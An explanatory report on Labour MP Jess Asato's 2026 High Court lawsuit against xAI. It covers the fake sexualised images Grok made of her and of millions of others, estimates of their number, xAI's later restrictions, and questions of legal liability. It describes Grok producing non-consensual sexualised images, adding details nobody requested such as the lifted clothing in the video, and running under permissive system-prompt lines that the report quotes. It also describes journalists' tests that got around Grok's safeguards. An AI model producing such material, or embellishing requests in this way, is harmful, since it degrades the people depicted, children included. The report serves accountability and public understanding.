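# Jess Asato's High Court lawsuit against xAI over sexualised Grok images

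## Who is Jess Asato suing, and what happened to her?

Jess Asato is the Labour MP for Lowestoft. On 3 June 2026 she sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in the High Court in London. The case concerns fake images and a video of her that xAI's chatbot, Grok, made in January 2026 at the request of X users. Some of the images put her in a bikini. The video simulated the preparations for a sexual assault, including the use of chloroform. Asato says that xAI misused her private information and broke UK data protection law. She wants damages, a declaration that the company acted unlawfully and an order to stop Grok from making such images of her. xAI denies liability, and no court has ruled on the claims yet.

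According to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), Asato also spent 18 months campaigning for a ban on nudification apps, which use AI to undress a person in a photograph or place them in a sexualised scene. She also wanted the Online Safety Act, the UK statute on illegal and harmful material online, to cover AI chatbots. She argued that a general-purpose system can do the same harm as a nudification app even if it wasn't built solely for that purpose.

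### The company and its names

xAI launched Grok in 2023 and advertised its looseness from the start. The company described a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would take on "spicy" questions most other AI systems reject, as Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* recalls. The same article dates the image-generating feature behind the January images to December 2025. Using it took very little effort. A user of X tagged Grok's account in a post and typed an instruction, known as a prompt, such as "hey @grok put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the result on the platform.

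Asato has sued only xAI, although Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owns both xAI and X, formerly Twitter. The defendant on her court papers is X.AI LLC, according to *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, by the legal news service JURIST. Even her allies don't always distinguish between the two companies. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *EVAW and 100 organisations and campaigners stand with Jess Asato MP* (2026), published in June, correctly names xAI in its opening lines but later quotes the coalition's head of policy praising her for taking "legal action against X".

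X and xAI face different complaints. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, is investigating whether X, as a platform, assessed the risk of illegal content and how fast it removed such content once it knew about it. Asato holds xAI responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok, and for the images that Grok then published.

The defendant has changed its name twice since the images appeared, first to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI. When a user of X asked Musk about the second change on 4 October 2026, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The new initials follow President Donald Trump's statement to the UN General Assembly in September that American government documents would use "super" rather than "artificial" intelligence. Musk had brought xAI into SpaceX only months earlier, as Chu noted in *Elon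 Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). By the end of October the company's lawyers were writing on behalf of SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The company must still answer the claim, because changing its name does not make it a different legal person. Asato sued it as xAI, which is still the clearest name for it.

### The images of January 2026

At the turn of the year, many X users were asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. In a post on 6 January, Asato called using AI to strip women without their consent "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate", according to court papers quoted by JURIST. From around 11 January, users began asking Grok for similar images of her. She posted again on 12 January, saying that she had not consented and that this was "digital sexual abuse". She also spoke about the fake bikini pictures in the House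 of Commons that month, as Corbett reported in *Lowestoft MP Jess Asato suing Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

Asato regards the images as a response to her criticism. The first images appeared five days after her first post, which is consistent with her view, but the timing alone cannot prove each user's motive.

The images varied more than the early headlines about bikinis suggested. Asato described them in a *WIRED* interview, which Tech Times UK relayed in October. Some of the bikini pictures exaggerated her breasts. Others added a swastika or a hammer and sickle, or showed her in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. "It's not just that it's nudified," Asato said. "Of course, much of my content wasn't." She said she objected to the lack of consent.

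Asato found the video the most disturbing. It was made from a real television interview she had given, altered to show men surrounding her, chloroform, and her skirt being lifted. It shows no nudity but implies that a sexual assault will follow. Her court papers call it the "Sexual Assault Video", and her lawyers allege that Grok added some of its details without any user asking for them.

Asato told the Press Association, a British news agency, that nobody could walk up to her in the street, strip her and put her in a bikini, and that she did not see why anyone should be able to do it online (remarks also reported in ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company over fake Grok*, 2026). She said the feeling was "not quite the same" as if it had happened physically, but "very similar".

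xAI does not appear to dispute that this material existed. Its lawyers say that the company removed AI-generated images of Asato, the chloroform video among them, according to a Reuters report published as Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The argument is therefore mostly about what the images amount to in law and who has to answer for them.

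### What came down and what stayed up

Asato says that she and other people reported the content to X, and that X repeatedly rejected their complaints and removed the material only after a lawyer wrote to the company. Lucie Audibert, one of her solicitors at AWO, a London law firm that works on data rights, told Computer Weekly that other people who came to the firm about Grok images had similar trouble. According to Audibert, X left much of the reported content up or took a long time to act on it, and even with lawyers involved it often took several rounds of letters to get everything removed. AWO has an interest in saying this because it runs a takedown service for such cases, but Audibert's description matches Asato's account.

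In early June, when the claim became public, AWO's legal director, Ravi Naik, said that the firm had already secured the removal of the offending images, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*. In October, however, xAI's lawyers said that the company had removed the images that breached its terms of use but had allowed others to remain available.

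These statements can be reconciled, though not very neatly. "Offending" may have meant the worst of the material, above all the video, in which case Naik's statement was true of those images but not of every fake image of her. Some copies may also have come down while others, or later reposts, did not. But it is hard to read the June statement as meaning that all the fake images of Asato had gone, because the company says in its defence that it left some up.

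xAI's lawyers say the company reviewed the images against its own terms and left up only those that complied. They add that reasonable viewers would recognise those images as fictitious and implausible, which is also the company's main answer to the privacy claim. Reuters' summary of the defence does not identify the images. The picture of the quintuplets would easily fit that description. If xAI left up any realistic pictures of Asato in a bikini, it will have more to explain, because those would fit the description much less well.

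Asato argues that later removal does not resolve her complaint, because "once the damage is done, the damage is done." She compared Grok to a car that leaves the factory with a fault. Recalling the car prevents further harm but does not help anyone already hurt.

### The court case so far

Asato's case is a civil claim, not a criminal prosecution. In a civil claim, one party asks a court to hold another legally responsible, usually to obtain money or a court order. Asato must show that her version of the disputed facts is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

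A claim of this kind starts with a claim form, a short document that identifies the parties and the nature of the dispute. The claimant then sets out her full case in the particulars of claim, where she says what happened, which legal duties the defendant broke and what she wants the court to do. The defendant answers in a defence, which admits each allegation, denies it or requires the claimant to prove it. The claimant may then file a reply. After these documents, which lawyers call pleadings, the two sides normally exchange relevant documents and witness statements. If they do not settle, a judge hears the evidence and decides.

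A pleading records what a party intends to prove, and a judge may later accept or reject any of it. This matters especially here because Asato's lawyers drew up her case from outside the company. Audibert has said that the legal team has "very limited information" about how Grok works, since private companies do not publish such things. The lawyers still make specific allegations about the system's inner workings, including that xAI told Grok in its standing instructions that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". That may well be right, but it has not yet been proven.

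On 19 November Asato said in a statement that xAI "admits" to having rewritten users' requests to add graphic details of its own. This is her characterisation of the company's defence, and its lawyers might put it differently.

Asato filed the claim on Wednesday 3 June 2026 and spoke to the press about it the next day. The case, number KB-2026-002373, is in the Media and Communications List, the part of the High Court's King's Bench Division that deals with defamation, privacy and data protection. The claim documents were not available when the law firm Slaughter and May wrote a client note about the case, *Who answers for AI*, so the note relied on what Asato's lawyers had said. It described the case as "believed to be" the first in English law about non-consensual intimate deepfakes, which are AI-made images that show a real person in an intimate way. It also reported that Asato had instructed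 Marie Demetriou KC, a leading barrister. Naik said the case was one of the first anywhere to test liability for the design of an AI system.

AWO said in June that Asato wanted an order requiring xAI to stop all further illegality, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal as *British Lawmaker Sues Musk’s xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026). The particulars of claim, which became public on Tuesday 28 July, made that request more specific. They asked for measures including "effective and permanent technical measures" to keep Grok from making manipulated images of her. Much of the coverage that day presented the request for an order as new, including MLex's *UK lawmaker Asato seeks court order to stop xAI’s Grok generating deepfakes* (2026) and The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026). As of 28 October, Tech Times UK noted, the court had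 granted no such order.

xAI did not respond to reporters in June or July 2026. Its defence is dated 29 October, three months after the particulars of claim came out, and Reuters reported on it on 19 and 20 November. In the defence, xAI denies any breach of Asato's privacy or data protection rights and says she is not entitled to the order she wants. No report up to early December mentions a reply from Asato, a hearing or a trial date.

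### Who has backed her

Asato has had unusually prominent support for a claimant in a privacy case. Keir Starmer, then prime minister and leader of her party, told reporters in early June that he backed the legal action "100%" and that Grok had created "disgusting images" of her. On 8 June the End Violence Against Women Coalition published a statement of solidarity from more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Rape Crisis England & Wales, the Fawcett Society, the Molly Rose Foundation and the domestic abuse charities Refuge and Women's Aid. The signatories want the courts to hold xAI accountable and hope the case will help other victims get redress.

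This support, including the prime minister's opinion of the images, is not evidence on the points a judge will have to decide, such as whether xAI is liable. It may have more effect on how many claims follow. Asato has said she went public partly to encourage other people whose pictures Grok had altered to come forward and seek legal help, and she has asked them to join the claim. AWO opened its takedown service in June, after she had filed, and Audibert later spoke of a "substantial number" of inquiries. Slaughter and May, which is not involved in the case, saw signs that similar claims were coming.

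## How many sexualised images did Grok make, and did xAI's restrictions stop them?

The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. Over the following week, xAI introduced restrictions that sharply reduced the number Grok posted there. The restrictions had much less effect on Grok's own app and website, where reporters could still generate such images weeks later. Researchers largely agree that the number of images was enormous, but none has established how many people they showed or how many of those people had not consented.

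### The 3 million estimate

The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that researches and campaigns against online hate. Grok's account on X posts its images publicly, so outsiders could collect them. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the period and sorted them with the help of an AI tool, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

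The results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, counted as sexualised. CCDH applied that share to the full total and estimated that Grok made 3,002,712 sexualised images. That is roughly 273,000 a day, or 190 a minute. In 101 of the sampled images the sexualised person appeared to be a child, which scales up to 23,338 images, or one every 41 seconds.

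The main estimate has a small sampling error. With a random sample of this size, the true total should lie within about 30,000 of the estimate at the 95% confidence level, if the tool sorted the images correctly. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes in sorting the images could affect the estimate more than chance does. If CCDH had wrongly counted one in twenty of all the images as sexualised, its estimate would be about 230,000 too high, several times the margin due to chance. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed", which should have caught the worst errors, but gave no error rate. Age is also hard to judge from an AI-generated image, which is presumably why CCDH referred to images that "appear to depict children".

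CCDH counted photorealistic images of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This definition is broad enough to include a fairly ordinary beach picture. CCDH also did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. MLex's headline calls all 3 million "deepfakes", which the data don't establish.

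Some of the real people in the images had certainly consented. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi, 2026) reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, believes the trend began with adult performers who asked Grok for sexual images of themselves. Other users then found that the same requests worked on people who had not consented. The number of images also doesn't measure the number of victims, since users could have one person's photograph altered many times, as they did with Asato's.

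*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on consent. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the user was replying to somebody else's post. This fits the many accounts of strangers altering women's photographs. But the percentages cover every use of Grok, including ordinary questions, and Bouchaud could say only that at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. A large share of the sexualised images were probably non-consensual, though I would not estimate a percentage from this data.

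The figure of 3 million is too low as a count of everything Grok made. CCDH looked only at public posts on X, so it missed whatever users generated privately in the app or on the website, and it stopped counting on 8 January.

### Other counts

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reached a lower estimate for The New York Times. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the roughly 4.4 million images Grok made between 31 December and 8 January, or at least 41%, were sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand.

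The newspaper's estimate of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's 3 million partly because CCDH included men and children and covered two more days, and because the newspaper meant its estimate to be conservative. Their totals for all Grok images are similar, at 4.4 million over nine days for the newspaper and 4.6 million over 11 days for CCDH. In the nine days before 31 December, Grok posted 311,762 images, about a fourteenth of the newspaper's total. Conger and colleagues date the surge to a post by Musk that day, which shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

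They also compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Grok's counts images and the forum's videos were generally more explicit. Researchers have a figure for how many people appeared on the forum, but nobody has produced one for Grok.

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, made a third count over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the other top five websites for such material averaged 79, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). CCDH's estimate works out to about 11,400 an hour and The New York Times's to about 8,300. The three figures agree reasonably well, given their different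 definitions and periods. All three counts depend on public posts, so none of them covers private use.

Bouchaud's study for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, began earlier and covered 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. A Google AI model classified 53% as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people as women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions, though a sample that small could not reveal an error of a few percentage points. About 6% of all the images, sexualised or not, showed public figures. The study identified more than 350 of them, around a third from politics, so Grok made images of many politicians besides Asato.

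The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit, counted requests rather than images. Its report *Grok’d* covers 1,625 requests made in one hour on 7 January, 1,168 about women and 457 about men. CIR classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised, compared with 66% of those about men. The requests about men more often aimed to ridicule. CIR found the posts by searching for keywords, so these percentages can't be generalised to all requests to Grok.

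Academic research has so far added little to the count. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study published in June 2026, repeats the 3 million figure, but its own measurements concern 4chan, an anonymous forum where users make fake sexual images on request. The study also kept only sexually explicit pictures, a stricter test that would probably exclude many of Grok's bikini images.

### The paywall and the block

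In his first public response, on 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

The first technical restriction came on 9 January, or late on 8 January according to The New York Times. Grok began telling X users they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, which had been free within daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The separate Grok app still generated images for free.

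Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. Paying users could still ask for the same things. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that paid accounts were responsible for 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and accuses X of making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. On the day of the change, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two methods users had for getting round Grok's safeguards. CIR did see one advantage in the paywall, because people who provide billing details are easier to trace.

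On Wednesday 14 January xAI went further, saying that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs to put real people in bikinis or similarly revealing clothes, even for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this ban was worldwide, but that a second ban, on generating new images of real people in such clothing, applied only in places "where it's illegal". xAI did not name those places. It was unclear whether Britain was one of them, because sharing an intimate deepfake was already a crime there but creating an explicit one of an adult became a crime only in February.

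The restrictions worked fairly well on X itself. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images at the turn of the year and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. Grok was also making fewer images overall by then, so the number of sexualised ones must have fallen even more steeply than the share. The timing suggests that xAI had tightened something before its announcement. But Conger and colleagues found that although Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis, it would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

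The restrictions also did not remove images already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Engadget noted that even after X had removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

### What testers found afterwards

Journalists soon found that Grok behaved differently outside its public account. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a male reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok undressed him for free in the app, on the website and in X's private chat window. The Associated Press found in January that a free X account in California could still produce non-consensual images. These checks show that the safeguards could fail, but they don't measure how often.

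Reuters ran a larger test, and the Irish Examiner carried its full report as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked it to show the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating way and told it that the person had not agreed, although the reporters had in fact agreed.

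| Dates of test | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. Across the whole test, Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Its other failures to produce the requested image were harder to interpret, because it sometimes gave an error message, did not respond or produced a picture of somebody else.

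The lower success rate in the second round might reflect a change at xAI, but with so few requests it could easily be chance. The company did not answer questions about it. The reporters also chose their own requests, so 82% and 67% are not the rates an ordinary user would see. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced none. Reuters gave no separate results for Britain, although one of its successful examples came from a reporter in London.

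Reuters gave OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama requests identical or nearly identical to those it gave Grok, and all three declined every time.

The later evidence has fewer numbers. NBC reported in April that people were still using Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. Computer Weekly mentions this report but gives no count of attempts or images. X's safety team responded to NBC's report that it prohibits users from generating explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people. This response is little evidence of how well the software enforces those rules.

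In June, five months after the block, *WIRED* found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. xAI and X did not answer *WIRED*'s questions, but the material disappeared soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some of the images may have been made before the block, so their presence alone does not prove that Grok was still making them.

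### What Asato can take from this

The evidence helps Asato most on whether xAI could have foreseen that people would use Grok in this way. Users began asking for images of her around 11 January. By then Musk had warned users about illegal content, AI Forensics had published its first count and xAI had put the image tools on X behind a paywall, so the company would struggle to argue that the requests about her were a surprise. AI Forensics makes a stronger argument, that xAI could have foreseen the abuse from the beginning because simple requests worked without tricking the system. The weight a judge gives either point will depend on the legal claims, since foreseeable harm is not automatically a misuse of private information or a breach of data protection law.

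Asato can also argue that safeguards were available. Three competitors' systems refused requests that Grok accepted, and xAI's measures reduced the share of revealing images on X within days. CIR adds that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, which a filter could have caught without much effect on other users. xAI could fairly reply that filters miss some requests and that users adapt, as the leotards suggest.

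The January block covered revealing clothing, so it might not have stopped several of the images Asato complains about, such as the one of her pregnant in a kitchen, or the chloroform video. Evidence that xAI could have stopped bikini pictures sooner therefore doesn't show that it could have stopped everything users made of her.

The large counts of sexualised Grok images don't include the known images of Asato, because CCDH, The New York Times and Oh had all stopped counting by 8 January, about three days before the first of those images appeared. The images of her were made after the paywall began and before the block, so the users who tagged Grok on X to get them were probably paying subscribers. xAI's records should show whether they were, what they typed and what Grok added.

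## Who made the images, the users or xAI?

Both the users and xAI had a part in making the images. Users of X chose Asato as the target and typed the requests. xAI's system turned those requests into pictures and a video, and posted them from Grok's own account. xAI says it did not decide what users asked for. Asato says the company should be held responsible for the images because it built, instructed and ran the system. English courts rarely hold the maker of a tool liable for what customers do with it, so her better argument is that xAI made and published the images itself. Slaughter and May noted in June that English courts had not yet applied privacy or data protection law to the output of generative AI.

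The Next Web's *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* describes the case as a question of authorship, between "the person at the keyboard or the company that built the machine". A judge does not have to pick one, because in English law two people can each be liable for the same harm. The claimant can recover her full loss from either of them, and the one who pays can ask a court to make the other contribute a share. So Asato can win without showing that the users were blameless. She could also lose on grounds unrelated to authorship, for example if the judge decides that the images did not intrude on her privacy, so a defeat would not necessarily "confirm that responsibility stops at the user", as The Next Web suggests it would.

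### From a request to a post

Once a user has tagged Grok under a photograph or clip and typed an instruction, xAI's software does the rest.

Grok's language model, which handles text, processes the user's instruction alongside the system prompt, xAI's standing instructions for all requests. According to Asato, Grok then rewrites the request before making an image. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, calls this "shadow prompting". The software turns the user's words into a different prompt, which the user never sees, and passes it to the next stage. Developers do this to get better results or to filter out illegal requests. A request such as "put her in a bikini" leaves out the pose, the lighting and the background, so some part of the system has to supply them. Salvaggio describes a common industry practice but does not show how Grok rewrote any particular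 request.

Grok also needs a picture to work from, usually the one in the post. But in her statement of 19 November, which Claims Journal carried, Asato said that the company "pulled images from across the internet". This could mean that Grok looked up pictures of her when a user made a request, or that xAI had collected them earlier to train the model. The first would connect xAI much more closely to the images of Asato.

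Grok then generates the picture or video, and xAI has a last chance to block it. Salvaggio notes that Grok already marked some images as "NSFW", or not safe for work, so that users had to click before seeing them. The image-recognition software that flagged those images could have kept them off the site. Such software often makes mistakes, as Salvaggio acknowledges, but xAI would have to explain why it was good enough to trigger a warning and not a block.

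Finally, Grok posts the result as a public reply. Salvaggio contrasts this with Adobe Photoshop, which does not publish anything automatically. Someone who fakes a picture in Photoshop sees it before deciding whether to share it, while a user who tags Grok in a public reply has to decide before knowing exactly what will appear.

The Next Web reported that users reshared the images of Asato and used them to generate further material, so a later picture may have been based on one that Grok had already made.

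### Who added what to the video

The video made from Asato's television interview shows why the rewriting matters.

| Part of the video | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Footage of Asato | A real television interview |
| The request to alter it | Users of X |
| The group of men and the chloroform | Unclear from the published accounts |
| The pulling up of her clothing | Grok, without any user asking, according to Asato's lawyers |
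| Publication on X | Grok's account |

JURIST's account of the particulars of claim names only the clothing as an addition, though it gives this as one example among others. If a user asked for a video of men about to assault her, xAI could say, perhaps accurately, that Grok merely filled in what the user plainly wanted. That would be a weak defence, because a human illustrator who accepted the same commission and thought of lifting the skirt would share responsibility for the drawing with the customer.

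This dispute should be easier to settle than most arguments about how AI works, provided xAI kept the user's words, the rewritten prompt and the finished video. If the clothing appears in the rewritten prompt but not in the user's words, Grok's language model added it. If it appears only in the video, xAI's system would still have added it, but the lawyers will have to argue about whether a request for an assault implied it.

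xAI's lawyers say in the defence that the company "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal. They make this point in answer to the data protection claim, where it matters who decided how Asato's data would be used. It is true of what the users typed. But if Asato is right about the rewriting, Grok worked from a different text, and xAI's own software wrote it.

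The bikini pictures are harder for Asato on this point because they largely match what users asked Grok for. It would help her to know whether any user asked for the exaggerated breasts in some of them.

### What xAI told Grok to do

The claim centres on Grok's system prompt. Besides the line about "no restrictions" on adult sexual or offensive content, Asato's lawyers allege that xAI included an instruction to "assume good intent". As a result, they say, Grok carried out requests that other chatbots would have refused. But The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that, by Asato's own account, the same instructions also told Grok to refuse help with criminal activity. xAI's lawyers can be expected to point out that the company therefore did not remove every limit.

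An unofficial copy of the instructions for one version of Grok gives some idea of how the permissions and limits fitted together. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, pre63, last updated it on 9 December 2025, about a month before the images of Asato appeared. At least part of it seems genuine, because it contains a line that Salvaggio quotes from xAI's published system prompt, saying that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

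In this copy, xAI tells Grok to refuse requests that show "clear intent" to engage in any of 12 activities. Three concern the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, and the ban on child abuse material extends to fictional depictions. The others include violent crime, hacking and making chemical or nuclear weapons. The list does not include sexual images of real adults who have not consented. xAI also tells Grok not to "enforce additional content policies", and says there are no restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes".

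If Grok worked under these rules in January, they could help Asato more than an instruction that removed all limits, because they would show that xAI had considered which sexual content to forbid and had not forbidden the kind she complains about. xAI could reply that the permission covers only fiction, and that a picture of a real MP is not fiction. That reply would be hard to reconcile with its defence, in which its lawyers call the images of Asato that it left online "fictitious".

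Nobody has shown, however, that Grok's account on X used this text, which is for the chat version of Grok 4. The pleaded sentence about adult and offensive content is not in it, but does appear in another unofficial copy circulating online, right after an instruction to decline once it becomes explicitly clear that a user wants sexual content involving a minor. In the version that pre63 posted, Grok has to ask for confirmation before generating a new image but can edit an existing one as soon as a user asks. xAI must know which instructions applied on the days in question, and this detail would be worth checking against them because users were editing photographs of real women.

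Asato must also connect the instructions to the images. In 2025 Grok briefly brought up "white genocide" in answers on nearly any topic, and xAI blamed an employee who had tampered with the system prompt, as Salvaggio recalls. That explanation makes it hard for xAI to argue that a line or two in the prompt makes no difference. But training data and filters also affect what Grok produces, so a judge may want to know how it would have responded to the same requests without the disputed lines. xAI could test this fairly easily, while Asato's lawyers would need access to the system.

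### Looser filters and "spicy mode"

Asato's lawyers also allege that xAI weakened safety filters it had used earlier, according to JURIST. Some evidence from outside the case supports this. Computer Weekly cites a CNN report that Musk asked his staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's safety restrictions because he was "unhappy about over-censoring", and that three members of xAI's safety team left soon afterwards. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company over his dismissal, says he complained repeatedly that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law.

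These accounts suggest that xAI loosened Grok on purpose, but they are about Grok in general. In the passage Computer Weekly quotes, the dangers Kim names are discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. He left in September 2025, before xAI launched the feature behind the January images, so he can say little about how the company prepared for it.

"Spicy mode" is a Grok setting for sexual content. The journalist Jess Weatherbed tried it in August 2025, when it was new, and asked for an image of "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys". *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok produced nude images of Swift. Weatherbed had chosen the spicy setting but had not asked for nudity. This was a single test of a very famous woman, so it does not show how often this happened. It matters for Asato mainly because xAI therefore had reason to know, five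 months before anyone made the images of her, that Grok could undress a real woman without an explicit request.

According to JURIST's report of the particulars, xAI moved spicy mode behind a paid subscription around 9 January. Users began asking for images of Asato about two days later. She can argue that xAI kept selling the feature after it knew what people were using Grok for. She would still need to show that spicy mode played a part in the images of her, because the users who tagged Grok on X may not have been using that mode.

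When she filed the claim, Asato said that Grok's ability to make such content was "not an accident, nor misuse, it is a design choice by its creators", according to Computer Weekly. The public evidence better supports a more modest version, that xAI chose to allow sexual content and did too little to exclude real people who had not agreed to it. It does not show that anyone at the company wanted Grok to make sexual images of Asato, but she may not need to prove that. *xAI liable for enabling Grok's deepfake sexualized images, UK lawsuit argues* (Howse, 2026) reports that the filings hold xAI liable because the model's design enabled it to generate the images. That argument does not depend on what anyone intended. Naik, her solicitor, has also said that the company's design decisions "should carry legal consequences".

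### Is Grok a "neutral bystander"?

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, and her co-authors have proposed terms for different ways chatbots contribute to violence against women. In "chatbot-enabled" abuse, a user commits the abuse with the chatbot's help. In "chatbot-driven" abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse and carries it out without particular prompting from the user.

McGlynn and colleagues put some of Grok's images in the chatbot-driven category because Grok sometimes added sexual details that nobody had requested, such as nipples or imitation semen, and so could turn a lawful image into an unlawful one. It then shared the result on X. They accept that users are responsible for their requests, but reject the idea that the service is a "neutral conduit", because it creates the material itself and circulates it automatically.

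The label "chatbot-driven" does not fit perfectly, because somebody had to ask Grok for each image and Grok did not start the abuse in the ordinary sense. A plain bikini picture, made exactly as the user requested, looks more like chatbot-enabled abuse. The lifted clothing in the video is a better example of chatbot-driven abuse. The distinction has no legal force of its own, but it is useful because it encourages a court to ask what Grok contributed to each image. McGlynn and her co-authors published it in March, before Asato sued.

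Asato made a blunter version of the argument after xAI filed its defence. She said the company "wants to have it both ways", according to Claims Journal. By her account, xAI admits that it built the model, rewrote requests, pulled in images and published the results, yet claims to be what she called "a neutral bystander without legal responsibility". xAI could admit all four acts and still deny liability without contradicting itself, because it also argues that the images it left online were not private. But if she has described the admissions correctly, they would make it much harder for the company to say that it had only provided a tool.

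xAI has been consistent in pointing to the users. Musk's January warning that they would face the consequences of making illegal content also opens the company's own lawsuit against a user in the United States, as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reported. McGlynn and colleagues found the same approach in xAI's published policies, which make users responsible for whatever Grok produces. A company can agree that with its users, but Asato made no such agreement when strangers altered her picture.

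### When the maker of a tool is liable

The leading English case on supplying tools that others misuse is *CBS Songs v Amstrad*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 1988. Amstrad sold a hi-fi system with two cassette decks that could copy tapes at high speed. Record companies sued because many buyers would obviously use it to copy music illegally, and Amstrad's advertising drew attention to the copying. The judges ruled for Amstrad because it had given buyers the power to copy but had not claimed to give them permission, and it had no control over the machines once it had sold them. Encouraging the public at large did not make Amstrad liable either, because a defendant generally has to induce a particular person to commit a particular wrong.

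Some of this applies to Grok, which also has many lawful uses. Musk may have encouraged the trend with his bikini post on 31 December, but he did not urge anyone to make pictures of Asato. If xAI had only sold software for people to run on their own computers, *Amstrad* would be a serious obstacle to her claim.

But xAI kept control of Grok. It handles every request and can refuse any of them, as it showed in mid-January when it stopped Grok's account from making most bikini edits. A tape deck also differs from Grok in that it only copies what the buyer puts into it. A closer comparison would be a shop that copied tapes for customers on request and then played them in the street.

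English law holds people liable for joining in someone else's wrong. The Supreme Court set out the conditions in *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd* (2015). Activists from the conservation group Sea Shepherd had attacked a fish farm's tuna cages in the Mediterranean in 2010, and the farm's owner sued the group's British arm, which had raised £1,730 for the campaign and given other minor help. The judges said that a helper is liable if the help is more than trivial, the helper and the wrongdoer are acting on a common design, and what they do is a wrong against the claimant. They decided by three votes to two that the British arm had contributed too little to be liable.

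xAI could not use that excuse, because Grok produced every one of the images. The common design would be the problem for Asato. The company would have to share the users' purpose, and quite possibly nobody who worked there knew that the requests about her existed. Her lawyers could argue that a company adopts its users' purposes when it offers to carry out their requests automatically and sets few limits. That would stretch the law considerably, since judges usually find a company's intentions in the minds of the people who run it.

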